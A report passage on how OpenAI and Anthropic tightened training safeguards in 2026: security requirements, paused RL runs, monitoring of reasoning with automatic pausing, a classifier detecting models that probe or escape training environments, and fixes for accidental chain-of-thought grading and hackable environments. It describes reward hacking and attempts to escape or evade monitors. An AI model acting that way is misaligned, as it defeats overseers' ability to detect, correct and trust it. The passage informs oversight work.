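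Other commitments concern when training may run. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for all workloads involving Astra or its cyber models, and many of them stayed paused until they met the new standard. This requirement resembles a safety case, a documented argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, but it covers security rather than the soundness of the rewards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and expanded its monitoring of reasoning and activations. Fortune (2026) describes a tool that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

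Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for pre-release models for several weeks that summer. Meanwhile, it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the environment, and modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand. Since its freeze in the spring, Anthropic has also required every repaired environment to get a new certification before returning to training. The company had found that it accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, and it now has technical measures to prevent this.

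The companies have published far fewer measurements of how well any of this works. Anthropic counted the environments it flagged during the freeze, but only an audit of the unflagged ones could show how many faulty environments it missed. The company admits that it missed some, and that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic flags. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing them. Similarly, a 30-minute alert can't help with activity that the monitor never detects.

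OpenAI measured the effect of its mistake with the graders and found no clear evidence that its models had become harder to monitor, though this does not show that no harm occurred. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It adds that Anthropic made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

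Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments is good evidence for removing such environments, but it didn't test whether the company's review process finds them. In its later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking get harder as models advance. It has since added pre-release tests that directly target the behaviour it missed, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.
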